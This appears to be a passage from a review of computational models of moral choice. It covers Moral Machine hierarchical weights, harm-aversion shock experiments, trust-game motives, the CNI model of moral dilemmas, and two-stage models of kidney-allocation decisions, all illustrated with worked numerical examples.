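| Benchmark 3 | 18 features | Each person's own | No |
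| Hierarchical model | 18 features | Each person's own | Yes |

The gap between benchmarks 1 and 2 measures the gain from replacing characters with more general features. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark 2 and the full model to individual weights, and the gap between benchmark 3 and the full model to group weights. Accuracy improved as the samples grew for every model except benchmark 3, which doesn't use other people's choices to infer a person's weights.

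However, only the comparison between benchmarks 1 and 2 isolates a single change. The hierarchical model is also the only one that includes correlations between weights, so these correlations account for part of its advantage over benchmarks 2 and 3, though the test can't show how much. The groups are also artificial, because Kim and colleagues sampled people from the whole website and treated each sample as one group. The results therefore support pooling in general but don't show that a country or culture is the right group to pool.

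Wiedeman and colleagues tested the assumption that weights are normally distributed, using simulated respondents whose true weights they knew. They created one population with normally distributed weights and five with skewed distributions, all with the same averages and covariances. They gave their Bayesian model the exact averages and covariances, but it always assumed a normal distribution. A neural network that learned to predict choices from the scenes, without estimating anyone's weights, outperformed the Bayesian model when that assumption was wrong.

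The researchers also tried adjusting the network to each person using eight of that person's answers, but dropped this because it made no significant difference. The network therefore gave the same prediction for everyone in a population who faced the same scene, and it still beat a model that estimated individual weights. These were simulations, and the network was trained on up to 2,000 people, far more than the 128 in the largest samples that Kim and colleagues used. Still, they show that a model can predict individual choices fairly well without any information about the individuals.

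### Response times as evidence of difficulty

Kim and colleagues also compared the model with people's response times, which they hadn't used to fit it. People should take longer to choose between options with similar utilities, because the choice is harder. The researchers inferred weights for 1,727 respondents in the United States, who had made 22,451 judgements, and left out answers that took more than two minutes. They defined the certainty of a decision as |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of swerving. A scene with p = 0.13 has a certainty of 0.37, and an evenly balanced one has a certainty of zero.

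People answered faster when the model's certainty was higher. This supports the model, since the fitting procedure would not have produced the pattern automatically. But the pattern could have other explanations. For example, scenes with many characters take longer to read, and people's choices in them may also be harder to predict.

The researchers suggested using response times as well as choices to infer weights, since a faster answer would indicate a larger difference in utility between the options. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) tested a related idea on data that included 1,200 people's answers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens five people and diverting it kills one. The paper used response times to predict which of two groups would react more strongly to a change in the question. Eight of the nine predictions were statistically significant, and all eight were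 correct.

In *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018) built response times into the model. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person then chooses the corresponding option. In their version, the speed of accumulation depends on the weighted features, so a larger difference in utility leads to faster and more consistent choices. They trained it on 6,500 decisions by 500 Moral Machine respondents and report that it predicted both choices and reaction times.

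A slow answer can also come from caution. In a drift-diffusion model, a cautious person's boundaries are further apart, so they take longer even when one option is clearly better. Andrejević, White and colleagues (2022), in *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution*, asked 122 people to judge how others had shared money. Participants slowed down when they expected to learn more about whether the recipient was deserving, and the fitted model explained this by boundaries that were further apart. A method that treated all slow answers as evidence of similar utilities would underestimate how strongly cautious people prefer one option.

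### How people might learn a group's norms

The hierarchical model comes from a theory of moral learning. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) tries to explain how children get from a few ambiguous observations of adults to judgements about people they have never met. It proposes that children infer the weights behind adults' behaviour instead of copying the behaviour.

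In this theory, the weights apply to relationships between people: oneself, kin, members of one's own group, all people, those with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. A person's concern for someone else is the sum of the weights on all the relationships that connect them, plus any personal attachment. That concern then enters the person's own utility:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

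Rᵢ is person i's own welfare, αᵢⱼ is i's concern for person j, and γᵢ is 1 minus the weight i puts on herself. Suppose someone puts 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her own group and 0.1 on all people, so her γᵢ is 0.5. Her concern for her sister, who belongs to the same group, is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5, and her concern for a stranger from another group is 0.1. If she gives up 4 units of welfare so that someone else gains 10, her utility changes by −(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.5 when the other person is her sister, and by −(0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 10) = −1.5 when it is the stranger. She therefore tends to help only her sister.

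An observer who sees enough of these decisions can infer the weights behind them. In the theory, the observer uses a hierarchical model, in which each person's weights vary around the average of their group. In simulations with 20 artificial agents in two groups, learners mostly saw the behaviour of their relatives and their own group. They quickly inferred the weights of those agents but remained quite uncertain about the other group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues left out correlations between weights for simplicity, and Kim and colleagues later added them.

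*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) provides some evidence that people make inferences like these. Participants predicted the choices of artificial agents with preset preferences. A Bayesian model that gradually updates its estimate of an agent's preferences described their predictions better than both non-Bayesian models and models that sort agents into a few types. This supports the claim about how people infer values, but not the separate claim that they adopt the values they infer.

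Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe two ways learners could adopt values. In external alignment, learners move their weights toward those of the people they care about. A child strongly attached to one caregiver ends up with that caregiver's values, while a child with a weaker attachment stays close to the group average. In internal alignment, learners change their weights to fit their feelings about particular people. A father who discovers that his child is gay may give less weight to the group boundary that excluded gay people.

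The simulations suggest that a society with narrow loyalties can come to value outsiders only through internal alignment, unless someone with impartial values is there to copy. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a random agent, concern for all people and for the wider cooperative community became dominant within three generations, compared with about ten when agents mostly formed attachments to those they already interacted with. These results follow from the theory's assumptions, and showing that moral change works this way would require data from real families and societies.

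The group average has a role in the theory that it doesn't have in the Moral Machine data. Members of a simulated society observe each other and adjust, which tends to draw their values together. The 99 Danes answered alone. Their average serves as the group norm in the model, but there is no evidence that they expect each other to follow it or even know what it is.

### People who differ from their group

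Kim and colleagues write that a group can be a country, a culture or a region. Most people belong to several groups. In the one-dimensional example, a respondent whose answers alone gave a weight of 3.0 got a final weight of 1.4 in a group with a mean of 1.0. If the analyst had put the same person in a group with a mean of 4.0 and the same variance, the final weight would have been 3.8. With only 13 answers, the choice of group can affect a person's inferred weight more than their answers do.

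Partial pooling still makes the estimates for most people more accurate on average. In the example, it does so for anyone whose true weight is within about 1.2 of the group mean, which includes more than 98 per cent of the group if the distribution is normal. But for a person whose true weight is 3.0, the average squared error rises from 1.0 to 2.6.

*Choosing for others changes dissociable computational mechanisms underpinning risky decision-making*, an experiment on gambling for oneself and for others, lists smoother handling of outliers as an advantage of hierarchical models. That makes sense when an outlier has misunderstood the task. In a study of moral views, an outlier may also be someone who holds a minority view, and the model pulls both kinds of outlier toward the majority in the same way.

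The problem is worse when a group contains a distinct minority. Suppose that 80 per cent of a population give youth a weight of 0.5 and 20 per cent give it a weight of 3.0. The mean and variance of these weights are both 1.0. If the sampling variance is also 1.0, a model that assumes a normal distribution moves each person's estimate halfway to the mean. The estimate for a minority member whose own answers give 3.0 falls to 2.0, a weight that nobody in the population has, while the estimate for a majority member whose answers give 0.5 rises only to 0.75.

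A mixture model handles this case better because it assumes several types of people and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type. Given the true types, it would assign the respondent with an estimate of 3.0 an 85 per cent probability of being in the minority and an expected weight of 2.6. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) fitted a two-type model to decisions in an experiment on moral concern in trade. Among the 108 participants who saw a neutral description of the situation, the model assigned 55 per cent to one type and 45 per cent to the other, whose "degree of morality" was about two and a half times as high. The analyst still has to choose the number of types, and a minority too small to form its own type would again be absorbed into a larger one.

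Complete pooling removes the differences between individuals. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study rules that give a minority of voters power, in proportion to its size, to block options it strongly opposes. Such rules can protect only people whose views are represented among the voters. If an analyst fitted a single set of weights to each country and then treated the countries as voters, a minority that made up 20 per cent of every country would have no voter to represent it.

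## Weights on harm, norms and inaction in laboratory experiments

In the Moral Machine analyses, each weight applies to a visible feature of the drawing, such as an old pedestrian or a red signal. Experimental psychologists often want to measure less visible tendencies, such as how much a person minds hurting a stranger or how firmly they keep to a rule against killing. They design a task in which each tendency should produce a distinct pattern of choices, then fit a model with a few parameters named after the tendencies. Having few parameters makes each one easier to estimate, but it is harder to show that a parameter measures the tendency it is named after.

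### Money against electric shocks

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to be "deciders" or "receivers". On each trial, the decider chose between a smaller sum of money with fewer painful electric shocks and a larger sum with more shocks. The decider always got the money, but the shocks went to the decider on some trials and to the anonymous receiver on others.

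The core of the model is the difference in utility between the more harmful option and the milder one:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is the decider's harm aversion. A decider with κ = 0 accepts any number of shocks for a profit, and one with κ close to 1 gives up large sums to avoid a single shock. The decider is indifferent when each extra shock brings in κ/(1 − κ) of extra money, so κ expresses this trade-off rate on a scale from 0 to 1. If money is measured in pounds, a κ of 0.2 corresponds to a price of 25p per shock, and a κ of 0.3 to 43p. If money is measured in pence, the same prices correspond to κ values of 0.96 and 0.98. A difference in κ is therefore hard to interpret until it is converted into a price.

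The choice rule is logistic, with ΔV multiplied by a consistency parameter γ, the inverse of the noise scale s. Because the weights on money and shocks must add up to 1, noise affects only γ. Two people who put the same price on a shock therefore have the same κ, even if one chooses less consistently.

*Modeling Morality in 3-D*, a review of this research, reports that the best-fitting of several models had one κ for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the receiver, a stranger. Crockett and colleagues found that most people's κ was higher for the receiver, meaning that they gave up more money to spare the stranger pain than to spare themselves. People also took longer over choices that affected the stranger.

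A fuller version of the model, in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, adds loss aversion. One option is the default, and the model multiplies any loss of money or increase in shocks relative to that default by a factor λ. A person with κ = 0.4 and λ = 1.5 would demand £1 to add a shock but pay only 44p to remove one. Without λ, both prices would be 67p. In the paper's two drug experiments, the full model correctly predicted 84 and 85 per cent of choices.

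Later experiments support the original finding but limit what it shows. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, asked 63 people to accept or reject offers that combined money with shocks, and varied separately who received each. As in the original study, people accepted fewer offers when a stranger took the shocks and they kept the money than when they received both. They accepted the fewest when they took the shocks and the stranger got the money. Their relative weight on harm in that condition did not correlate with their weights in the others. Someone who gives up a lot of money to spare a stranger pain may therefore be unwilling to suffer for a stranger's profit, a trade that the original task did not offer.

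When a stranger received the shocks, Volz and colleagues also found no significant difference between offers that gave the money to the participant and offers that gave it to the stranger. The higher κ for strangers may therefore reflect general caution in choosing for someone else more than reluctance to profit from their pain.

*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* repeated the task online with imaginary shocks. Participants chose the milder option in 46 per cent of trials when the shocks were for someone else and in 37 per cent when the shocks were for themselves. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) splits κ again, into separate values for gains and losses, because the extra concern for strangers depends on the context. Each split makes κ a more accurate measure of a person's behaviour in a particular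 situation but a less informative measure of the person in general.

### Fairness and guilt

Similar models can separate motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. In a trust game, an investor sends tokens to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies them, and the trustee decides how many to return. A trustee who returns half may dislike unequal outcomes, or may dislike disappointing the investor. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* calls these motives inequity aversion, citing the economists Fehr and Schmidt, and guilt aversion. For a trustee who has more than the investor, Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is:

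U = x − β(x − y)

x is what the trustee keeps, y is what the investor gets, and β is the trustee's dislike of being ahead. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* uses a different function for guilt:

U = (1 − θ)M − θ·max(E − S, 0)

M is the money the trustee keeps, S is the amount returned, E is the amount the trustee thinks the investor expects, and θ is sensitivity to guilt.

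*The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* distinguishes the two motives with a game in which only the trustee knows the true multiplier. For example, an investor might send 10 tokens, believe they will become 40, and expect 20 back.

| True multiplier | Trustee holds | Guilt-averse trustee returns | Inequity-averse trustee returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
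| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

Some trustees were moral opportunists, who switched to whichever principle cost them less. An opportunist would return 10, 20 and 20 tokens in the three rows. The paper's model combines money, guilt and inequity, and describes each trustee with two parameters. All three types behave identically when the multiplier is 4, but their choices in the other rounds reveal their motives. In *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, which used the same model, trustees also divided 100 points among descriptions of their own strategy, such as splitting the tokens evenly or meeting the investor's expectations. Researchers can compare these self-reports with the inferred motives, though people may not know their own motives well.

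### Parameter recovery

A model can contain a parameter that the task can't measure. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, returning one more token costs the trustee one token and closes the gap by two, so it is worthwhile whenever β is above 0.5. Trustees with a β of 0.6 and 0.9 both return exactly half, so if they choose without noise, their choices don't reveal which β they have.

Researchers can detect such problems before they collect data by testing parameter recovery. They choose parameter values, simulate the choices of participants with those values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. The simulation should use the same questions and number of trials per participant as the real experiment, because a method that works with a thousand trials may fail with forty.

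If every trial in the shock task offers between 25p and £1 per extra shock, a person with κ = 0.6, whose price is £1.50, and a person with κ = 0.9, whose price is £9, will both refuse almost every offer, so their choices will barely distinguish them. A wider range of offers fixes this. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* took this approach with a set of 42 choices, each matched to the indifference point of a simulated decider.

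The other failure occurs when different combinations of two parameters predict the same choices. A decider with κ = 0.4 and λ = 1.5 and one with κ = 0.5 and no loss aversion both demand £1 per added shock, so trials that only add shocks to the default cannot tell them apart. Adding trials that remove shocks solves this, because the first decider would pay up to 44p to remove a shock and the second up to £1.

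Successful recovery shows that the procedure would find the right values if people chose as the model assumes. It provides no evidence that people do choose this way, because the artificial participants' choices were generated from the model.

### Consequences, norms and inaction

In the trolley problem, someone who would kill one person to save five may care a great deal about the five, or may care little about killing. People with strong psychopathic traits tend to favour killing the one, which seems more likely to reflect little concern about killing than unusual concern for the greater good.

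Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, addressed this with process dissociation, a technique from memory research. They compared incongruent dilemmas, in which a harmful act has better overall consequences, with congruent ones, in which it doesn't. The model has a utilitarian parameter U for choosing by consequences and a deontological parameter D for rejecting harm whatever the consequences. With probability U, a person accepts the harmful act only in incongruent dilemmas. Otherwise, the person rejects it in both kinds with probability D and accepts it in both with probability 1 − D. This gives two equations:

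P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U)D

U is the rate at which someone rejects harm in congruent dilemmas minus the rate in incongruent ones, and D is the incongruent rate divided by 1 − U. If someone rejects harm in 80 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones, U is 0.30 and D is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71.

Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. A single scale running from deontological to utilitarian could not have shown these separate effects. But in all these dilemmas the harm comes from acting, so a high D could also come from a general reluctance to act.

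The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, separates the two by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires action. Its processing tree has three steps:

1. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences.
2. Otherwise, with probability N, the person does what the norm requires.
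3. Otherwise, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

In one scenario, the reader directs a hospital where a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, a medicine would stop the virus from spreading but kill the student. In the other two, the virus will kill her unless she goes home for treatment, which might spread it. In the table, r stands for (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability of acting for neither reason, and the response rates are invented.

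| Version | Better consequences | Norm | P(action) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give medicine, virus deadly to others | Act | Don't act | C + r | 0.44 |
| Give medicine, virus causes cramps | Don't act | Don't act | r | 0.24 |
| Send student home, virus causes cramps | Act | Act | C + (1 − C)N + r | 0.64 |
| Send student home, virus deadly to others | Don't act | Act | (1 − C)N + r | 0.44 |

The first rate minus the second gives C = 0.20. The fourth minus the second is also 0.20, and dividing it by 1 − C gives N = 0.25. The second rate, 0.24, equals 0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − I), so I is 0.60. The third equation was not needed to find these values, so its predicted rate of 0.64 serves as a check. Real rates rarely fit the equations exactly, so researchers estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood and test how well the model fits.

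*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. People with stronger psychopathic traits had lower values of all three parameters, including C (concern for consequences), which explains the puzzling trolley results. More reflective people had higher values of C and even higher values of N (sensitivity to norms). This is hard to reconcile with the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which deliberation leads to utilitarian judgements and emotional reactions lead to deontological ones. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found a similar effect in experiments.

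Estimates for individuals are less certain. If the person in the table answered the original set of 24 dilemmas, six of each type, we could estimate the difference between their average rates of action when consequences did and didn't favour acting. The true difference is 0.20, but the estimate would typically be off by about 0.19. Researchers later expanded the set to 48 dilemmas to make it more suitable for studying individuals, according to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures. This would reduce the error to about 0.14.

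### What the parameters measure

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) objects to treating a bias toward inaction as an alternative to deontological thinking, since "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule and anyone who follows it will be reluctant to act. Gawronski and Ng accept that the preference for inaction (I) can count as deontological, but defend measuring it separately from sensitivity to norms (N) because the two can move in opposite directions. When experimenters ask people what they would do instead of what is acceptable, N falls and I rises. In an ordinary trolley problem, these changes would offset each other.

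A more difficult objection is that reversing a dilemma can change the strength of the norm as well as swapping action and inaction. In one scenario, participants decide whether a surgeon should kill a patient for organs, and in the reversed version they decide whether to stop another surgeon from doing so. Baron and Goodwin argue that the prohibition on killing is much stronger than the duty to intervene. According to Gawronski and Ng, the parameter I captures this asymmetry. But they acknowledge that the model assumes a single N for norms that forbid action and norms that require it, and that the original task, which most studies use, can't test this. Other researchers let participants skip dilemmas, which made it possible to estimate two values of N, and found that norms requiring action had the stronger influence. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option distorted the answers, since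 74 per cent of skips came from dilemmas in which norms and consequences conflict.

Baron and Goodwin also asked participants which option had better consequences and which one followed a norm, and the answers often differed from those the model assumes. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defended the model in reply, in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*. Gawronski and Ng explain that the model's parameters describe whether answers conform to a pattern, regardless of what people were thinking. An analysis of the individual scenarios found the expected patterns in all but one, about a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, and led to a recommendation to drop that scenario.

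This defence makes the parameters less informative, because if N only describes a pattern of answers, a low N doesn't show that someone cares little about norms. Baron and Goodwin (2021) suggest in a further response that people with psychopathic traits may interpret ambiguous scenarios differently, and the pattern alone can't rule that out.

The same response points out that the model needs many "perverse" answers, which go against both norms and consequences. With the estimates from *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction*, a study of Chinese adults (C = 0.12, N = 0.25, I = 0.45), the model predicts that people will act 36 per cent of the time when both norms and consequences oppose acting. In the hospital scenario, that would mean killing the student to prevent stomach cramps. Gawronski and Ng reject the word "perverse" as a moral judgement by the researchers, but concede that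 the model can't estimate all of its parameters for people who always follow consequences or always follow norms.

The order of the steps in the tree is also arbitrary. The invented rates in the hospital table fit several models perfectly:

| Model | Consequences | Norms | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNI: consequences first | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NCI: norms first | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| CAN: differences between average rates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

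Whether this person is more sensitive to norms or to consequences depends entirely on the model. Gawronski and Ng report that all the original findings held up after a reanalysis with norms first. This supports comparing groups on the same parameter, but comparing one person's C with their N is still unreliable. The CAN scores avoid this problem because they don't place one consideration before the other. The scores for consequences and norms are, in effect, AMCEs. *CAN Algorithm*, which proposed the scores, also describes a fourth model, in which norms and consequences compete directly. That model also fits these rates perfectly.

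### Behaviour outside the task and concrete attributes

The best evidence on whether these parameters predict behaviour unrelated to killing or saving comes from two experiments on cheating, which Gawronski and Ng summarize. Participants predicted 70 coin flips and could lie about how many they got right. In one experiment, the three best reported scores won $50 each. In the other, each reported correct prediction earned ten cents for charity. People with a higher N cheated less in both experiments. People with a higher C did not cheat more for charity, although cheating served the greater good.

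A weight on age applies only where ages differ, but anyone can check whether a patient is 30 or 70, while experts disagree about which norm a scenario involves. In this respect κ is closer to the weight on age, because shocks and money can be counted. The CNI dilemmas vary only whether an action's benefits are larger or smaller than its harms, so we can't use C to work out how many lives would make up for breaking a norm. A hospital also couldn't use the public's N to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Concrete attributes may also affect C without appearing in the model. Gawronski and Ng expect people to judge the consequences differently if the person they would sacrifice is a relative or a war criminal.

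The Moral Machine and the CNI model both measure a preference for inaction. Moral Machine respondents leaned slightly toward letting the car stay on course, while the Chinese participants leaned slightly toward action (I = 0.45). The people and the tasks were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But I is the least stable of the three CNI parameters, with a correlation of only 0.41 between tests a month apart, compared with more than 0.8 for C and N. The general preference for inaction that I is meant to measure may depend heavily on what the action is.

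## Whether people decide by a stable weighted sum

A fitted weight describes a person well only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the person adds considerations up, so that each one shifts the choice by the same amount whatever else is true of the options. The second is that the person does this in much the same way from one day to the next. The low month-to-month correlation of the CNI model's inaction parameter already casts doubt on the second assumption. Most of the direct evidence on both assumptions comes from studies of a single decision, namely which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

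### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between January and July 2024. They recruited members of the public through an online platform and asked them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant first said which facts about a patient should and shouldn't count, then decided three cases and explained their reasoning. The first case was tailored to the participant and set two features they had called relevant against each other. The other two were the same for everyone. The researchers took them from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) because many people in that study had changed their answers to them.

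In one of the shared cases, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one dependent and has waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three years. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A, but for different reasons. One thought the pros and cons cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longest. Another reasoned that 10 years would be long enough for A's child to grow up and disregarded B's extra decade, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A third participant couldn't decide, so they used years of life as the tiebreaker and chose B.

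Half of the participants used a threshold or transformed a feature in some other way before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them didn't want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's, because they thought the suffering was enormous either way. Four cared about waiting time mainly once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewer had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis. Seven ignored differences they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list.

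Psychologists call shortcuts like these heuristics, meaning strategies that ignore part of the information to make a decision quicker or easier. Two came up repeatedly in hard cases. Eight participants based their decision on a single feature, usually after discarding others. Four used a form of tallying, which means counting the points in each patient's favour. One of the four came close to using a weighted sum. This participant gave one patient three points (for dependents, years of life and normal weight) and the other patient two (for work hours and waiting time), then remarked that dependents and years of life counted for more anyway.

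Other rules are further from a weighted sum, in which a child adds the same amount to a patient's score whether the patient is 30 or 60, and whether or not the other patient also has a child. Two participants counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in one case than in the other because the two patients in that case were more alike in other respects.

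But the interviews also contain evidence for weights. The researchers described five strategies, including gut feeling, avoiding regret and if-then rules, and asked participants how well each matched their own. Many chose priority weights as the best match, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues consider these answers less informative than the reasons people gave for their decisions, partly because participants mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

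The reasons people give are imperfect evidence too, because people may not know what drove their choice, and asking them to explain it can change it. While they were talking, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One said that work hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. The interviews show that people describe rules that a weighted sum can't represent, but with only three cases per person, they don't show whether the same people would follow these rules when clicking through 60 cases on their own.

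### Editing features before comparing them

To look for such rules in people's choices, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model with two stages. In the first, each feature passes through its own editing rule, which can leave the feature alone, flatten it, cut it off at a threshold or ignore it. In the second, the model compares the edited features of the two patients. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing A over B is:

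P(A over B) = σ(Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σᵢ hᵢ(bᵢ))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is the choice rule. The model estimates the editing rules from one person's choices.

Cousins and colleagues derive this formula from four axioms:

1. **Complementarity.** The order of presentation makes no difference. If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, they choose B over A 30 per cent of the time.
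2. **Weak transitivity.** The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. **Codomain span.** For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible second patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability. This is a technical condition.
4. **Noninteractive compositionality.** Anyone who knows how changing one feature affects the choice, and how changing another feature affects it, can work out the effect of changing both.

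The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single score and that the probability of choosing one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For example, if σ is the logistic curve, log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. Someone who chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, has log-odds of 1 for each, so they choose A over C with log-odds of 2, or 88 per cent of the time. The fourth axiom implies that the score is a sum with one term per feature.

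The assumptions so far don't require the terms to be linear. Logistic regression, the weighted sum with a logistic choice rule, also assumes that every extra unit of a feature adds the same amount, so that hᵢ(x) = wᵢx, and that σ is the logistic curve. Replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve gives the rule that Noothigattu and colleagues used.

Many of the rules from the interviews are therefore compatible with adding up features. Considering whether a patient has dependents, but not how many, breaks only the linearity assumption. Counting children only when the patient is young breaks the fourth axiom, but Cousins and colleagues offer a weaker axiom that lets some features change the editing rules for others.

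Ignoring small differences is a bigger problem, even for the more flexible model. Suppose three patients are identical except that they have waited one, three and five years, and a person ignores gaps of two years but not of four. This person is indifferent between the first and second patients and between the second and third, yet prefers the third to the first. This pattern violates weak transitivity, and no scores can produce it, because the two indifferences would make all three scores equal. Seven of the 20 interviewees described a rule that ignores small differences. Cousins and colleagues accept that real decisions sometimes violate their axioms, which they intend partly as a description of how people would ideally like to decide.

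They tested the model on choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. For each person, they fitted several models to 70 per cent of the answers and predicted the rest. They also created five artificial decision-makers that followed heuristics from the interviews. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out answers.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Artificial decision-makers |
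|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices no more accurately than logistic regression in the first study and one percentage point more accurately in the second. Accuracy had a standard deviation of five or six points, so that difference is negligible. The gap was larger for the artificial decision-makers, whose rules were nonlinear by design. One gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model found both thresholds, so the method can detect such rules from 1,000 answers.

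The researchers use P4, a real participant in Study One, to illustrate what logistic regression misses. According to the fitted two-stage model, it mattered a lot to P4 whether a patient had any dependents, but a second dependent added little. Extra years of life mattered only for patients without dependents. In the logistic regression, dependents and drinking were P4's most important features and past crimes hardly mattered, but the model could not represent the threshold or the interaction. Its accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.78 for the two-stage model.

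An example shows why fitting a straight line to a threshold effect loses so little accuracy. Suppose that having any dependents adds 1.0 to a patient's utility, however many there are. For patients with zero, one or two dependents, the best-fitting straight line adds 0.5 per dependent.

| Dependents | Actual difference in utility | Difference with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One against none | 1.0 | 0.5 |
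| Two against none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two against one | 0 | 0.5 |

The wrong weight changes the predicted choice only if the remaining features favour the other patient by an amount between the values in the two columns. If one patient has two dependents and the other has one, for example, the remaining features must favour the patient with one dependent by between 0 and 0.5. These are close calls, where the person's answers are hard to predict even with the right model, so the error barely lowers held-out accuracy.

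The error matters more when someone uses the weight to make decisions. If one patient has five dependents and another has one, the linear model gives the first an advantage of 2.0, although the person whose choices produced the weight sees no difference between one dependent and five. An allocation rule based on that weight would favour larger families, contrary to that person's view. Two equally accurate models can imply quite different reasoning by the same person, and they may give different answers in cases unlike those used to test them.

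For the same reason, the two-stage model's account of P4 remains uncertain. The two models' accuracies differ by less than the variation between repeated tests, which was four or five points for each model, and the researchers did not interview P4 about the threshold. They call the model "cognitively faithful", but the evidence that it describes real reasoning comes mostly from interviews with other people and from simulations in which the rules were known. A stronger test would repeatedly ask each person about the cases in which the two models disagree. Researchers have also fitted neural networks to Moral Machine data. These networks can learn thresholds too, but nobody can identify the thresholds by inspecting the network.

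### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

A weighted sum implies a trade-off rate between any two features with nonzero weights, but some people refuse certain trades whatever the rate. In *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock described exchanges that people consider wrong even to contemplate, typically because they trade something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child and saving the hospital a million dollars. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the child. When the choice was between two children's lives, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

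A choice between two kidney patients is of the second kind, which Tetlock calls tragic. The interviewees accepted that somebody had to make it, but almost all of them rejected using race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being prompted. Most also rejected using work hours, either because they considered them medically irrelevant or because they thought it unfair to tie a transplant to a patient's productivity. Keswani and colleagues note that some people treat fairness as an absolute constraint, while others balance it against other considerations.

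A weight of zero can mean either that someone considers a feature irrelevant or that they think nobody should be allowed to use it. The difference matters for policy, because the first person may not mind if a hospital uses work hours to break ties, but the second will. If the rest of the group cares about work hours, partial pooling in a hierarchical model would pull both people's weights away from zero, so the model would assign the second person an exchange rate for a trade they consider illegitimate.

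People can also refuse to trade considerations off against each other by putting one strictly first. Boerstler and colleagues programmed an artificial participant to do this as a benchmark for their first study. It gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents and breaks ties by choosing the one who drank less, then the one with fewer crimes, then the one who would gain more years of life. A patient with one fewer dependent therefore never gets the kidney, however many more years they would gain.

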